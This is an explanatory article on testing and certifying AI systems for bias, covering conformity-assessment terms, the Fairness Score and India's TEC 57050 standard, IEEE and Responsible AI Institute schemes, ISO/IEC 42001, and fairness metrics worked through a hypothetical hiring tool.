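# Testing and certifying AI systems for bias: procedures, assessors and effects on developers

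## What bias certification is and what it is supposed to achieve

Bias certification is the practice of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system for bias and then formally stating that the system, or the people and procedures behind it, meets set criteria. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats, or performs for, different groups of people. Independent bodies have long examined electrical appliances and children's products in a similar way, putting a mark on those that pass. Related but looser forms of assessment include audit reports that give no verdict and public scores.

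Supporters of bias certification want it to inform buyers, regulators and the people affected by a system, who cannot inspect it themselves. They also want it to lead developers (the organisations that build the systems) to build less biased ones because someone is checking. The first aim is more modest, and it is much less certain that checking changes what developers build.

### One hiring tool, and two meanings of discrimination

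Suppose a vendor sells a program that ranks job applicants from their applications, and an employer interviews the top 200. If 500 men and 500 women apply and the top 200 contains 125 men and 75 women, the selection rate, or the share of each group selected, is 25% for men and 15% for women. US hiring audits commonly use the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, in this case 0.6.

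A hiring program can disadvantage women without anyone at the vendor intending it. For example, it might have learned from past hires to mark down gaps in employment, which more women than men might have. The legal term for this is disparate impact, which means a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group (a group defined by a characteristic that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability). If an engineer had written code to take points off women's applications, that would be disparate treatment, which the law firm Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, defines by the employer's intention to discriminate.

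Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not rule out bias, because other features act as stand-ins for it. Ferrara uses "disparate treatment" more broadly than lawyers do, for any model whose reasoning depends on group membership, intended or not, and adds that such a model can favour women on one feature and penalise them on another. If the two effects cancel, the selection rates come out equal, and a certifier who looked only at those rates would pass the model.

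It is also hard to determine what caused a gap. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) lists several possible causes for a screening program: a flaw in the training algorithm, a programmer's typing error, training data that reflect society's past discrimination, and chance, without any discrimination. Most bias tests measure results, which are easier to measure than motives.

A gap in selection rates does not by itself break the law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment and applies to AI hiring tools (National Law Review). But an employer can defend a tool that produces a gap. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the statute, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question is whether the tool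 measures what the job requires. How strict that test should be is now in dispute, though the answer would not change the hiring tool's 0.6. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the commission that selection procedures are presumptively job-related and that only irrational or arbitrary ones can create disparate-impact liability.

### Test, audit, declaration, certification, accreditation

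People who discuss AI often use these words interchangeably. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Each of its terms refers to a different thing someone might do about the hiring tool.

A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, running the thousand applications through the tool and recording the results, 25% and 15%, is a test. It does not establish whether those results are acceptable.

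In the ISO/IEC sense, an auditor gathers information about a tool and judges how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. The information may include selection rates and the vendor's records of the training data and of who approved the release. In AI, the word "audit" covers almost any examination of a system. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, distinguishes governance audits (reading policies and documents), empirical audits (comparing inputs with outputs) and technical audits (examining code, data and method). The forum also concludes that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance, which vendors tend to leave out of their publicity.

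When a vendor itself announces that its tool meets a standard, it has made a declaration. Even if a consultant did the analysis, ISO/IEC counts the work as the vendor's own so long as the consultant acted on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, say that industries generally use declarations where a failure would do little harm, or where the law can punish a false claim or get the product off the market.

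Certification requires a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the tool. An employer that tests a hiring tool before buying it is independent of the vendor but intends to use the tool, so it cannot certify it in this sense. An accreditation body examines the certifier and attests that it is competent and impartial. It does not assess the hiring tool, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" tool is misusing the word. All these activities, including the vendor's own declaration, are forms of conformity assessment.

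### The parts of a scheme

A certification scheme sets out what to examine, against which requirements, and how. A scheme for the hiring tool would need the following, in this order.

1. The *scope* fixes what the certificate covers: one version of the tool, say, for ranking applicants to warehouse jobs, tested for sex and race. Omissions matter here. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord and ignores the heating element. A hiring certificate that leaves out disability has a similar hole in it.
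2. The *criteria* state what the tool must achieve. A performance criterion sets a result, such as a minimum impact ratio (the pass mark), and leaves the vendor free to reach it by any method. A design criterion prescribes the method, for example a particular set of training data.
3. The *measurement* is the procedure and the data: whose applications go through the tool, how many of them, and how anyone knows which group each applicant belongs to.
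4. The *assessor* carries out the test or audit, and need not be the body that issues the certificate.
5. Somebody then reviews the evidence and takes a *decision* that the tool has or has not met the criteria. A procedure that no tool can fail lacks this part.
6. The *published mark* tells outsiders the outcome. It conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC notes that it does not of itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.
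7. *Surveillance* means repeating the checks after the certificate is out. AI needs more of it than kettles do, because developers retrain their models, in some cases weekly or even daily according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and retraining can introduce new biases that the original figures do not show.
8. *Withdrawal* cancels the certificate when the tool no longer meets the criteria. Suspension does the same for a limited time.

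### Products, processes, organisations and people

The vendor could seek a certificate for the tool, for the way it builds its tools, for the company, or for its engineers. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish these four types of certificate in *AI Certification*. A buyer who confuses them will believe more than the certificate supports.

A product certificate comes closest to what a rejected applicant would care about, but it covers only one version of the system in one use. If a second employer interviews the top 20 applicants instead of the top 200, the selection rates may be quite different, and nobody could have predicted them from the certificate.

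A certifier that examines the development process might confirm that the vendor documents its data and tests every release on men and women separately. This is useful because no outsider could discover it by watching the tool at work. But a vendor can follow each step faithfully and still ship the tool with the ratio of 0.6. None of the seven programmes and proposals that Cihon and colleagues reviewed certified processes as such.

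A certificate for an organisation typically attests to its management system, meaning its policies, lines of responsibility and internal checks. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, notes that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, although separate standards govern the two. The working group doubted that certifying the management system would satisfy new laws, some of which may require a certificate for the particular AI system.

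Certifying a person shows that they knew the material when they were assessed. Finland's online course Elements of AI gives a certificate to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least half on those attempted. That is reasonable for civic education, but it provides no evidence about any product. Cihon and colleagues rate certificates for individuals low on accuracy and on the likelihood of achieving their purpose, partly because knowledge of fairness methods goes out of date and moral character is hard to test. A well-trained engineer may also have a manager who pushes for a quick release.

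Cihon and colleagues describe two ways any of these certificates can fail. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, the object carries the mark but does not meet the criteria. In *means-ends decoupling*, it meets the criteria, but doing so does not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to use one demographically diverse dataset, which holds systems back once a better dataset appears. Stricter assessors help with the first problem but not the second, which they may worsen by enforcing badly chosen criteria.

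### Where the proposal came from

Tutt argued in 2017 for a US federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with power to keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. He compared algorithms to drugs because the workings of both can be opaque. Drug companies often cannot predict how a compound will act in the body, and regulators learned to demand evidence before sale after disasters such as one in 1937, when a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous antifreeze without testing the mixture for toxicity. One of Tutt's sample standards would require, with 95% confidence, that the pool of job applicants favoured by screening software not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%. He adapted it from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact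 ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact. He also sketched a lighter option, in which third-party organisations certify a system's code or training data so the developer need not publish trade secrets.

Harm from a biased program is harder to notice than harm from a poisonous drug, because an applicant whom a program has ranked 340th seldom learns why. Tutt sees this as a stronger reason to review programs before sale, since lawsuits and damaged reputations will come too slowly when harms are hard to trace. The same difficulty means that a bias regulator would get fewer warnings than the FDA does when its own tests miss something. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, later raised a different concern, that oversight by an "FDA for AI" could decay into "check-box certification" and give industry an opening to capture the regulator.

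Cihon and colleagues started from a market problem, which is that sellers of AI know far more about their systems than buyers do. Bias is especially hard for outsiders to detect because it shows only over many observations. An applicant can't tell from one rejection whether a system is biased, but an organised third party can collect a thousand rankings, which might reveal it, and use a certificate to share the finding with people who couldn't have made it themselves. Cihon and colleagues expected developers to respond to certification, based on evidence from other industries. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These findings are correlations, and companies that were already careful may have been more likely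 to apply.

### How a test might change a developer's behaviour

The hope that testing reduces bias runs together four mechanisms, which work on different people and need different things to be true.

The commercial argument for certification is that buyers prefer certified products, so vendors reduce bias to win sales. Buyers would have to recognise the mark, trust it and value what it certifies, and the extra sales would have to cover the cost of assessment. This is harder in hiring, because the employer picks the tool and the applicant bears the bias. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum expects market pressure where users can choose between products, but job applicants can't choose the tool used to assess them. Employers would therefore need another reason to prefer certified tools, such as conviction, fear of a lawsuit or a customer's insistence. Malta's government opened a voluntary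 certification programme for AI systems in summer 2020, and when Cihon and colleagues wrote the following year it had received no applications. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute still listed weak demand among the main gaps and wanted governments to create demand by favouring certified systems in their own purchasing. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a UK government team, suggests that such incentives will move only some firms: a few seek certification out of conviction or for their brand, the moderately engaged respond to self-interest, and the least engaged may need rules.

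Publicity puts pressure on developers by embarrassing them, and it doesn't require a certificate. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study that published the error rates of named companies' facial analysis products for men and women with lighter and darker skin. For this to work, the results must name the developer, reach an audience whose opinion matters to it, and allow comparison with rivals. Someone must also retest the product, or the developer can apologize without fixing it. Voluntary certification is badly suited to this because a vendor that fails can keep quiet and look exactly like one that never applied. Unless the scheme publishes its refusals, failure won't have the serious consequences that Cihon and colleagues consider necessary.

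Legal penalties apply regardless of public opinion, and Cihon and colleagues report higher compliance in mandatory schemes than in voluntary ones. But a penalty for failure requires a definition of failure, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit without setting a pass mark. The measure must also match what the law forbids. An impact ratio is relevant to disparate impact, but it does not show whether the tool measures what the job requires. Someone must also enforce the rule against a party that can change the system. A fine on the employer affects the vendor only through contracts or lost sales. If companies are penalized for a bad result but not for having no result, the sensible choice for a cautious company is not to test.

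Measurement may also reveal a problem that the vendor's own staff did not know about, which they then fix. This does not depend on buyers, journalists or courts, but the test has to provide enough detail for staff to act on. The selection rates of 25% and 15% show a disparity, but not that employment gaps cause it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum says that empirical audits in general seldom reveal why a problem exists or how to resolve it. Staff therefore need access to the model and its data, a remedy that works, and permission to spend time on it or to delay a release. They also have to reduce the bias itself rather than just improve the metric, since a metric can reward the wrong behaviour, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns. An engineer could raise the ratio above 0.8 by adding weak female candidates to the interview list, and the tool would pass the test while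 still marking down strong female candidates for their employment gaps.

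## How the published schemes work, from application to certificate

A certifier has to choose what to measure, how to combine the measurements and what result counts as a pass. Few certifiers publish all three choices. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) sets out all three in a proposal that covers the process from the first look at the data to the certification decision. Its first author works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical division of India's Department of Telecommunications. TEC later built a national standard around the same calculations. Most other schemes rely mainly on documents that the applicant supplies.

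### The Fairness Score, step by step

The certifier first lists the protected attributes in the data, such as sex and race, and decides which group is privileged for each. It also sets a tolerance band, which is how far a measure may stray from its ideal value. Agarwal and colleagues use 10% in either direction and would narrow the band where bias does more harm. They concede that someone could rig the result through the choice of groups, and leave the problem to later research.

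The measurements come in two batches. The first two describe the training data. One is the favourable-outcome rate of the unprivileged group minus that of the privileged group. The other is the first rate divided by the second, which the paper calls "disparate impact", although it is a ratio and not the legal concept. The developer then trains the system, the certifier runs it on test data that include the correct answers, and three more measures follow:

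- The *equal opportunity difference* compares the groups on the share of people with a "yes" in the data whom the system also accepts.
- The *equal mis-opportunity difference* makes the same comparison for people with a "no" in the data.
- The *average odds difference* is the average of those two gaps.

A certifier may substitute other measures, and the choice among them is a subject of its own. Whatever the choice, the next step condenses the results into a Bias Index for each protected attribute *i*:

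$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of measures, *M*ᵢⱼ is the value of measure *j* for attribute *i*, and *M*′ⱼ is that measure's ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. A second formula of the same kind combines the indexes of all *m* attributes into one Fairness Score:

$$FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^2}$$

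A perfectly fair system has an index of 0 for every attribute and a score of 1. Under the paper's thresholds, a system counts as unbiased for an attribute if its index is at most 0.1, and as fair overall if its score is at least 0.9.

Suppose the hiring tool that selects 125 of 500 men and 75 of 500 women learned from the past decisions of an employer who accepted men and women at those same rates, 25% and 15%. The certifier tests it on 1,000 old applications for which the employer's decisions are known. The tool selects 80% of the men and 80% of the women the employer had accepted (100 men and 60 women). It also selects 25 of the 375 men and 15 of the 425 women the employer had turned down.

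| Measure for sex | Value | Ideal | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates, training data | −0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Ratio of rates, training data | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | 0.031 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Average odds difference | −0.016 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.1712. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.185, so the tool is biased with respect to sex. If race and age both had a perfect index of 0, the Fairness Score would be 0.893, just below the threshold.

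Nearly all of that index comes from the ratio. The same was true in one of the paper's experiments, which used an insurer's data on which customers wanted vehicle insurance. Women's favourable-outcome rate was only 3.4 percentage points below men's, but both rates were low, so the ratio was 0.75, which pulled the score down to 0.888. The paper nevertheless reports no significant bias in this dataset, so a certifier who followed its text would reach a different verdict from one who applied the 0.9 threshold.

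In the other experiments, the score rose when researchers removed a bias they already knew about, which is the minimum requirement for such a measure. A model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year scored 0.646, with indexes of 0.19 for race, 0.31 for gender and 0.49 for marital status. Rebalancing the data for marital status raised the score to 0.891. On German credit data, rebalancing for sex raised the score from 0.896 to 0.914, which took it past the threshold.

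The tenth of the twelve steps, the decision, is the vaguest. The certifier may issue the certificate based on the earlier observations, but the paper does not specify whether one bad index blocks a certificate when the overall score is good enough.

In the eleventh step, if a developer refuses to share its training data, the certifier leaves out the first two measures and notes the omission on the certificate. In the example, this would lower the index for sex from 0.185 to 0.020 and raise the score for sex alone from 0.815 to 0.980, without any change to the tool. The score would rise because the tool agrees with the employer's past decisions about equally well for both sexes, even though those decisions were the source of the bias. Agarwal and colleagues foresee some of this difficulty. They want the test data in such cases to be close to unbiased, and suggest that the law could oblige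 developers to hand over training data. Without either, the certifier would be measuring how closely the tool reproduces past decisions.

The last step is periodic recertification, for which the paper sets no interval.

### India's national standard

The paper is dated 19 January 2022. Five weeks later, TEC asked for suggestions on how to run a voluntary fairness assessment, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*. TEC issued a draft standard on 29 December 2022, and the industry body nasscom (2023) commented on it. The final version, TEC 57050:2023, appeared in 2023.

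The standard takes its main calculations from the paper. In *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) trace both the Bias Index and the Fairness Score to the earlier paper. Two of the three worked at TEC, so they were in a position to know. Most of what the standard adds comes before those calculations. A questionnaire first sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias. The assessor then picks measures and thresholds that suit the use, and tests the system under several scenarios. Thresholds that vary with the use are more sensible than a universal 0.9, but two passing systems may have passed different tests.

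The standard mainly covers tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records) and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It therefore suits a credit-scoring model much better than a chatbot. The 2025 paper proposes extending it to images, free text and large language models.

OpenGov Asia reports that an organisation can use the standard to assess itself or submit to an independent audit. TEC also signed an agreement with IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, to build tools for assessing and certifying systems. In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) describe one result, a web-based program that takes an evaluator through the three stages and produces a report that follows TEC's certification template. More than two years after the standard came out, they wrote that practical tools for applying it "remain largely absent".

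Their program also changes the formula, measuring a system's distance from a baseline model trained to be fair instead of from the ideal values of 0 and 1. Prakash and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and compared the baseline with a model they had deliberately trained on race-related features without any fairness constraint. The baseline was further from parity on all five measures in their results. Its gap in favourable outcomes, for example, was 18.7 percentage points, against 10.6 for the other model. Under the original formula, the baseline's Bias Index would be 0.38 and the other model's 0.18. The paper does not make clear whether the two sets of results compare the same groups. If they do, a model could score worse against this baseline by treating people more equally.

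*Nishpaksh* names no certified system, although an example would have been relevant to its subject, and no public announcement of one has turned up. There may be unpublicised certificates, but probably few systems have been certified, since the 2023 standard still lacked practical tools in January 2026.

Making certification compulsory might change this. The draft envisaged that regulators in some sectors could require certificates from third-party auditors. BSA (2023), a lobby group for the software industry, objected and wanted developers to assess themselves. It called the scoring too prescriptive and argued that no professional body trained or governed AI auditors, so the quality of audits would vary and probably depend on the price. BSA's members would have paid for the audits, but its concern about auditors was reasonable because the scheme needed them. In October 2026 India's telecom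 regulator proposed rules for operators' use of AI. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) lists the main duties as board-approved policies, risk classification, human oversight and reports of serious incidents, and does not include a fairness certificate among them.

### Schemes that score documents

IEEE, the international engineering association, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, which has separate criteria for bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. The bias criteria, in IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*, concern whether the organisation around a system can keep the system's bias within acceptable limits. They include no counterpart to the Fairness Score.

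IEEE calls the factors that help with this "drivers", a word that is easy to misread, since a driver in this sense holds harmful bias down. There are six:

- competent governance
- a clear account of what the system is for
- a fit between the system and the setting where it operates
- a justification for any use of protected characteristics
- monitoring
- the ability to correct bias once somebody finds it

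The single "inhibitor" is a lack of openness about how the developer made its decisions, including its choice of data.

An assessment starts with a risk profile, which rates the system as low, medium or high impact. Higher-impact systems must meet more requirements. The applicant then supplies evidence, which for the hiring tool would include test results, logs of any tuning on local data, the plan for intervening when bias becomes unacceptable, and an organisation chart showing who is responsible for bias. Assessors mark most requirements from 1 to 5, and 3 ("meets baseline requirements") is usually enough.

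The published criteria do not set a maximum gap between groups. The applicant chooses its own bias thresholds and has to justify them, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 might pass if its vendor had documented the figure and the assessor accepted the reasons. But the scheme also covers things that a score does not measure, such as whether the vendor would notice if the ratio later fell to 0.4. Outsiders can't repeat the assessment, because the public document describes only the top of three tiers of criteria. IEEE states that the document is not an IEEE standard, which means that it did not go through the association's consensus process.

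ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that drafts audit criteria with the help of volunteers, prefers criteria that the audited organisation either meets or fails. This leaves less to the auditor's discretion than a scale from 1 to 5, and makes it harder for strong governance to compensate for a missing bias test. It also makes the wording of each criterion very important, since a tool that did badly in a bias test will still pass if the criterion requires only that the test took place.

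The Responsible AI Institute, a membership-based non-profit, uses a points system. Its draft *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022) describes an assessment of one AI system through 89 questions in six areas, including bias and fairness. Auditors ask for documents to support each answer. A sample question from the human resources version is whether a team member has expertise in employment discrimination. A "yes" earns three points and a "no" earns none, and the evidence is that person's profile. The question is sensible, but the answer gives no information about the system's selection rates.

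To pass, a system needs at least half the available points in every area. The total then decides the grade, from "Certified" at 50% through Silver and Gold to Platinum at 80%. The minimum for each area prevents developers from making up for a bias score below 50% with excellent cybersecurity, but it is low. If the six areas carried equal weight, a system with 50% for bias and 86% for each of the others would receive Platinum.

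### A pilot at a Canadian bank

The institute tried out its scheme in 2023, in a pilot run by the Standards Council of Canada. The pilot covered Next Best Conversation, a recommender system at ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta. The system suggests topics for staff to discuss with customers.

RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three phases. The institute first adapted its questions to this use, drawing on ATB's documentation, research into possible impacts and the views of subject experts. ATB then answered the questions and submitted supporting documents, and the reviewers asked for more where something was missing or unclear. FAIRLY AI, a company that sells compliance platforms, helped test and evaluate the controls that required extra expertise. After a final deadline, the institute scored the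 answers and documents and awarded the system a provisional certification.

The account gives no score and no results for any group of customers. A biased system might prompt staff to discuss investments with men and overdrafts with women of similar means. Detecting this would require comparing the system's suggestions across groups, and the account does not mention anyone doing so. The evidence it describes is what ATB wrote about its own system, plus whatever FAIRLY AI checked.

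ATB was also an easy first case. It was a member of the institute and had built up its responsible-AI practice with the institute's support, and the institute chose it because that practice was mature. The discussion of assessors considers how independent such a certifier can be. The pilot does show that a well-prepared bank can get through the procedure. A harder trial would have secretly included a system with a known bias to see whether the reviewers caught it, but the account describes no such test.

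The institute has since given "badges" to at least one software company, Blackbaud. In 2026 it launched a laboratory that tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries, which is separate from testing for bias.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The Canadian pilot also tried out ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, under which organisations are certified. When the British certifier BSI audited Axis Bank, one of India's largest private banks, it examined the bank's AI governance, its risk management and how it carried out projects, according to BSI's *Axis Bank is first FS institution globally to receive AI certification* (2026). The "first" in that title refers only to financial institutions that BSI itself has certified.

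A bank can hold this certificate and still run a biased lending model, without having deceived anybody. The standard requires an organisation to identify its AI risks, decide how to treat them and check that staff follow those decisions, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. Suppose a bank lists sex bias as a risk, requires a test before every release and sets its own minimum impact ratio of 0.5. A new model scores 0.6, the responsible manager signs the form, and the bank puts the model into use. An auditor would find the risk register, the test and the signature in order. At a large bank, the auditor also checks only a sample of projects, which may not include the biased model.

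The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company with a working management system is more likely to have test results and to know whom to call when they are bad. To learn the result itself, the buyer would need to see the test or a certificate for that particular AI system. RAI Institute reports that the Standards Council learned from the pilot how a certificate for an AI system might link to one for the management system behind it.

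### Where a certifier could find its criteria

Several technical standards address bias directly, and a certifier could borrow from them instead of writing its own requirements. The earliest ISO/IEC document, the 2021 technical report TR 24027, defines terms and describes ways to measure bias. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report, including unrepresentative samples, badly chosen labels and people's tendency to trust whatever a machine recommends.

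Its 2024 companion, TS 12791, describes techniques for reducing bias at every stage of a system's life, according to the scope statement in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2025). It applies to systems that classify cases or predict a number, so it would cover the hiring tool. India proposed in September 2025 to adopt the text unchanged. CEN/CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024) records that Europe had approved it provisionally in October 2024, for an initial three years.

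The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a standard for managing bias under the EU's AI Act, prEN 18283, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The definition of bias in its abstract includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A certifier that relied on this part of the definition alone would let the provider and deployer decide which biases count and give the job applicant no say.

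IEEE also has a formal standard on bias, IEEE 7003, which is separate from CertifAIEd. It centres on a "bias profile", a running record of whom a system affects, which biases its makers considered and what they did about them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) offers to help clients create one.

These documents would give a certifier a common vocabulary, a list of places to look for bias and a set of recognised remedies. They are less useful for setting pass marks. A certifier could require a vendor to apply one of the techniques in TS 12791, but that would be a design criterion and would not limit the size of the gap that remains. The certifier must base that limit on the law, the use in question or its own judgement.

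### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Object certified | Numerical pass mark | Independent measurement | Validity period | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Score | One AI system | 0.9 overall, and an index of at most 0.1 per attribute | Yes, the certifier runs the test | Periodic recertification, no interval | None proposed |
| Indian standard, TEC 57050 | One AI system | Thresholds chosen for each use | Only if the organisation opts for an outside audit | No published figure | No published list |
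| IEEE CertifAIEd | A system and the organisation around it | Usually 3 out of 5, with no limit on bias | Mainly a review of the applicant's evidence | None in the published criteria | None in the published criteria |
| Responsible AI Institute, 2022 draft | One system in one use | 50% of points in each area | Mainly a review of documents | None in the draft | None in the draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | None for bias | Audit of governance and practice | Normally three years, with yearly checks | Certifiers announce some holders |

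Only the first two schemes measure bias itself numerically, and they have produced the fewest certificates. The ISO/IEC certificate has large, named holders but is the furthest from measuring bias. One possible explanation is that companies choose the certificate they can be sure of getting. A bank can write a missing policy before the auditor returns, but it may need months to fix a bad impact ratio. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however, because hardly anyone publishes the number of applications or refusals.

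The last two columns matter because an employer that sees a mark on a vendor's website needs to check whether the mark is genuine and whether it has lapsed, and which version of the tool it covers. Without a register, the employer has to ask the vendor.

### One score or several

Combining everything into one number can hide a disadvantage to one group, as the hiring tool shows. With sex, race and age in the calculation, the tool scored 0.893 and failed. If the vendor persuades the certifier to add disability, and the tool has a perfect index there too, the score becomes 0.907 and the tool passes. The score rises only because the disadvantage to women, which hasn't changed, is averaged over four attributes instead of three.

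The index for a single attribute also does not show which group is worse off, because the formula squares every gap and so removes the minus signs. An index of 0.185 for sex could mean that either men or women are treated worse. The procedure does not test combinations of attributes, because Agarwal and colleagues consider it impractical to test them all together. A tool that treats white women and black men well but black women badly may therefore show only mild bias for sex and for race.

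They argue that a single score is needed because people use different measures, which makes systems impossible to compare. They have a point, since an employer choosing between two hiring tools will not read forty figures for each. The procedure also calculates an index for every attribute, because they do not want the score to be used alone.

Two scores are comparable only if the certifiers used the same measures, the same attributes and similar data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the score can still be used to compare systems when certifiers have chosen different measures, but in the worked example, leaving out two measures moved the score for sex from 0.815 to 0.980, a bigger change than most of those in their own experiments. A certifier who can guarantee that the measures, attributes and data match could just as well publish the separate results.

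Buyers need a simple figure, which could be the worst index instead of an average. A certifier could put that index on the certificate, name the group it concerns and refuse any tool whose worst index is above the limit. The hiring tool's certificate would then show 0.185, for women, however many other attributes the vendor asked to add. Employers could compare this figure between tools as quickly as they could compare averages.

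## Measuring bias and setting the pass mark

A certifier has to choose a measure of bias before it can set a limit. The usual measures are all calculated from the same records, but a tool can pass on one and fail on another. The certifier also needs data on enough applicants to distinguish bias from chance, and a reason for the limit it sets.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

The simplest measures need only a count of who applied and whom the tool selected. For a group *g*:

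$$\text{selection rate}_g=\frac{\text{selected applicants in } g}{\text{all applicants in } g}\qquad \text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{highest selection rate}}$$

For the hiring tool, the selection rates are 25% for men and 15% for women, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6.

Error rates also require the correct answers. In the test on old applications these were the employer's past decisions, so a "suitable" applicant here is one whom the employer accepted. The two rates are:

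$$t_g=\frac{\text{suitable applicants selected in } g}{\text{all suitable applicants in } g}\qquad f_g=\frac{\text{unsuitable applicants selected in } g}{\text{all unsuitable applicants in } g}$$

A tool has equal error rates if *t* and *f* are each the same for every group. The hiring tool meets only the first condition, since *t* is 80% for both sexes but *f* is 6.7% for men and 3.5% for women.

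Calibration concerns what a score means. A tool is calibrated across groups if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{suitable}\mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{men})=P(\text{suitable}\mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{women})\quad\text{for every } s$$

If a tool outputs only yes or no, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which compares the share of selected applicants who are suitable between groups. For the hiring tool, that share is 100 of 125 men and 60 of 75 women, or 80% for both.

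### Why a certifier has to choose

The tool's unequal *f* is not something the vendor could fix while keeping everything else the same. Let *p* be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its applicants who are suitable (25% of the men and 15% of the women), and let *v* be the share of selected applicants who are suitable. Selected applicants consist of suitable ones, a fraction *tp* of the group, and unsuitable ones, a fraction *f*(1 − *p*). So *v* = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which rearranges to:

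$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups, any difference in *f* comes from *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.333 for the men and 0.176 for the women. With *v* and *t* both at 0.8, the formula gives the 6.7% and 3.5% above. Predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool never selects an unsuitable applicant. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores, where the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

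The table compares the tool with two versions the vendor might build instead. In cells with two percentages, the first is for men.

| | As tested | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women selected | 125 and 75 | 115 and 77 | 100 and 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 72%, 93% |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 6.7%, 3.5% | 4%, 4% | 2.7%, 7.1% |
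| Selected applicants who are suitable | 80%, 80% | 87%, 78% | 90%, 70% |

A tool that made no mistakes would select 125 men and 75 women, an impact ratio of 0.6, so a certifier that requires 0.8 would refuse it. Whether that refusal is absurd depends on whether the base rates are true or only reflect the employer's past bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study of age discrimination by Sariola and colleagues, who found that classifiers that looked unbiased still had a 10% disparity after the biased labels in the test data were corrected.

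This is the best argument for using selection rates in hiring, where the correct answers are mostly a matter of opinion. Error rates are more attractive in lending, where the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, though not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates also have legal support as a measure, or did until recently. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Under the Guidelines, a gap too small to breach the 0.8 limit can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

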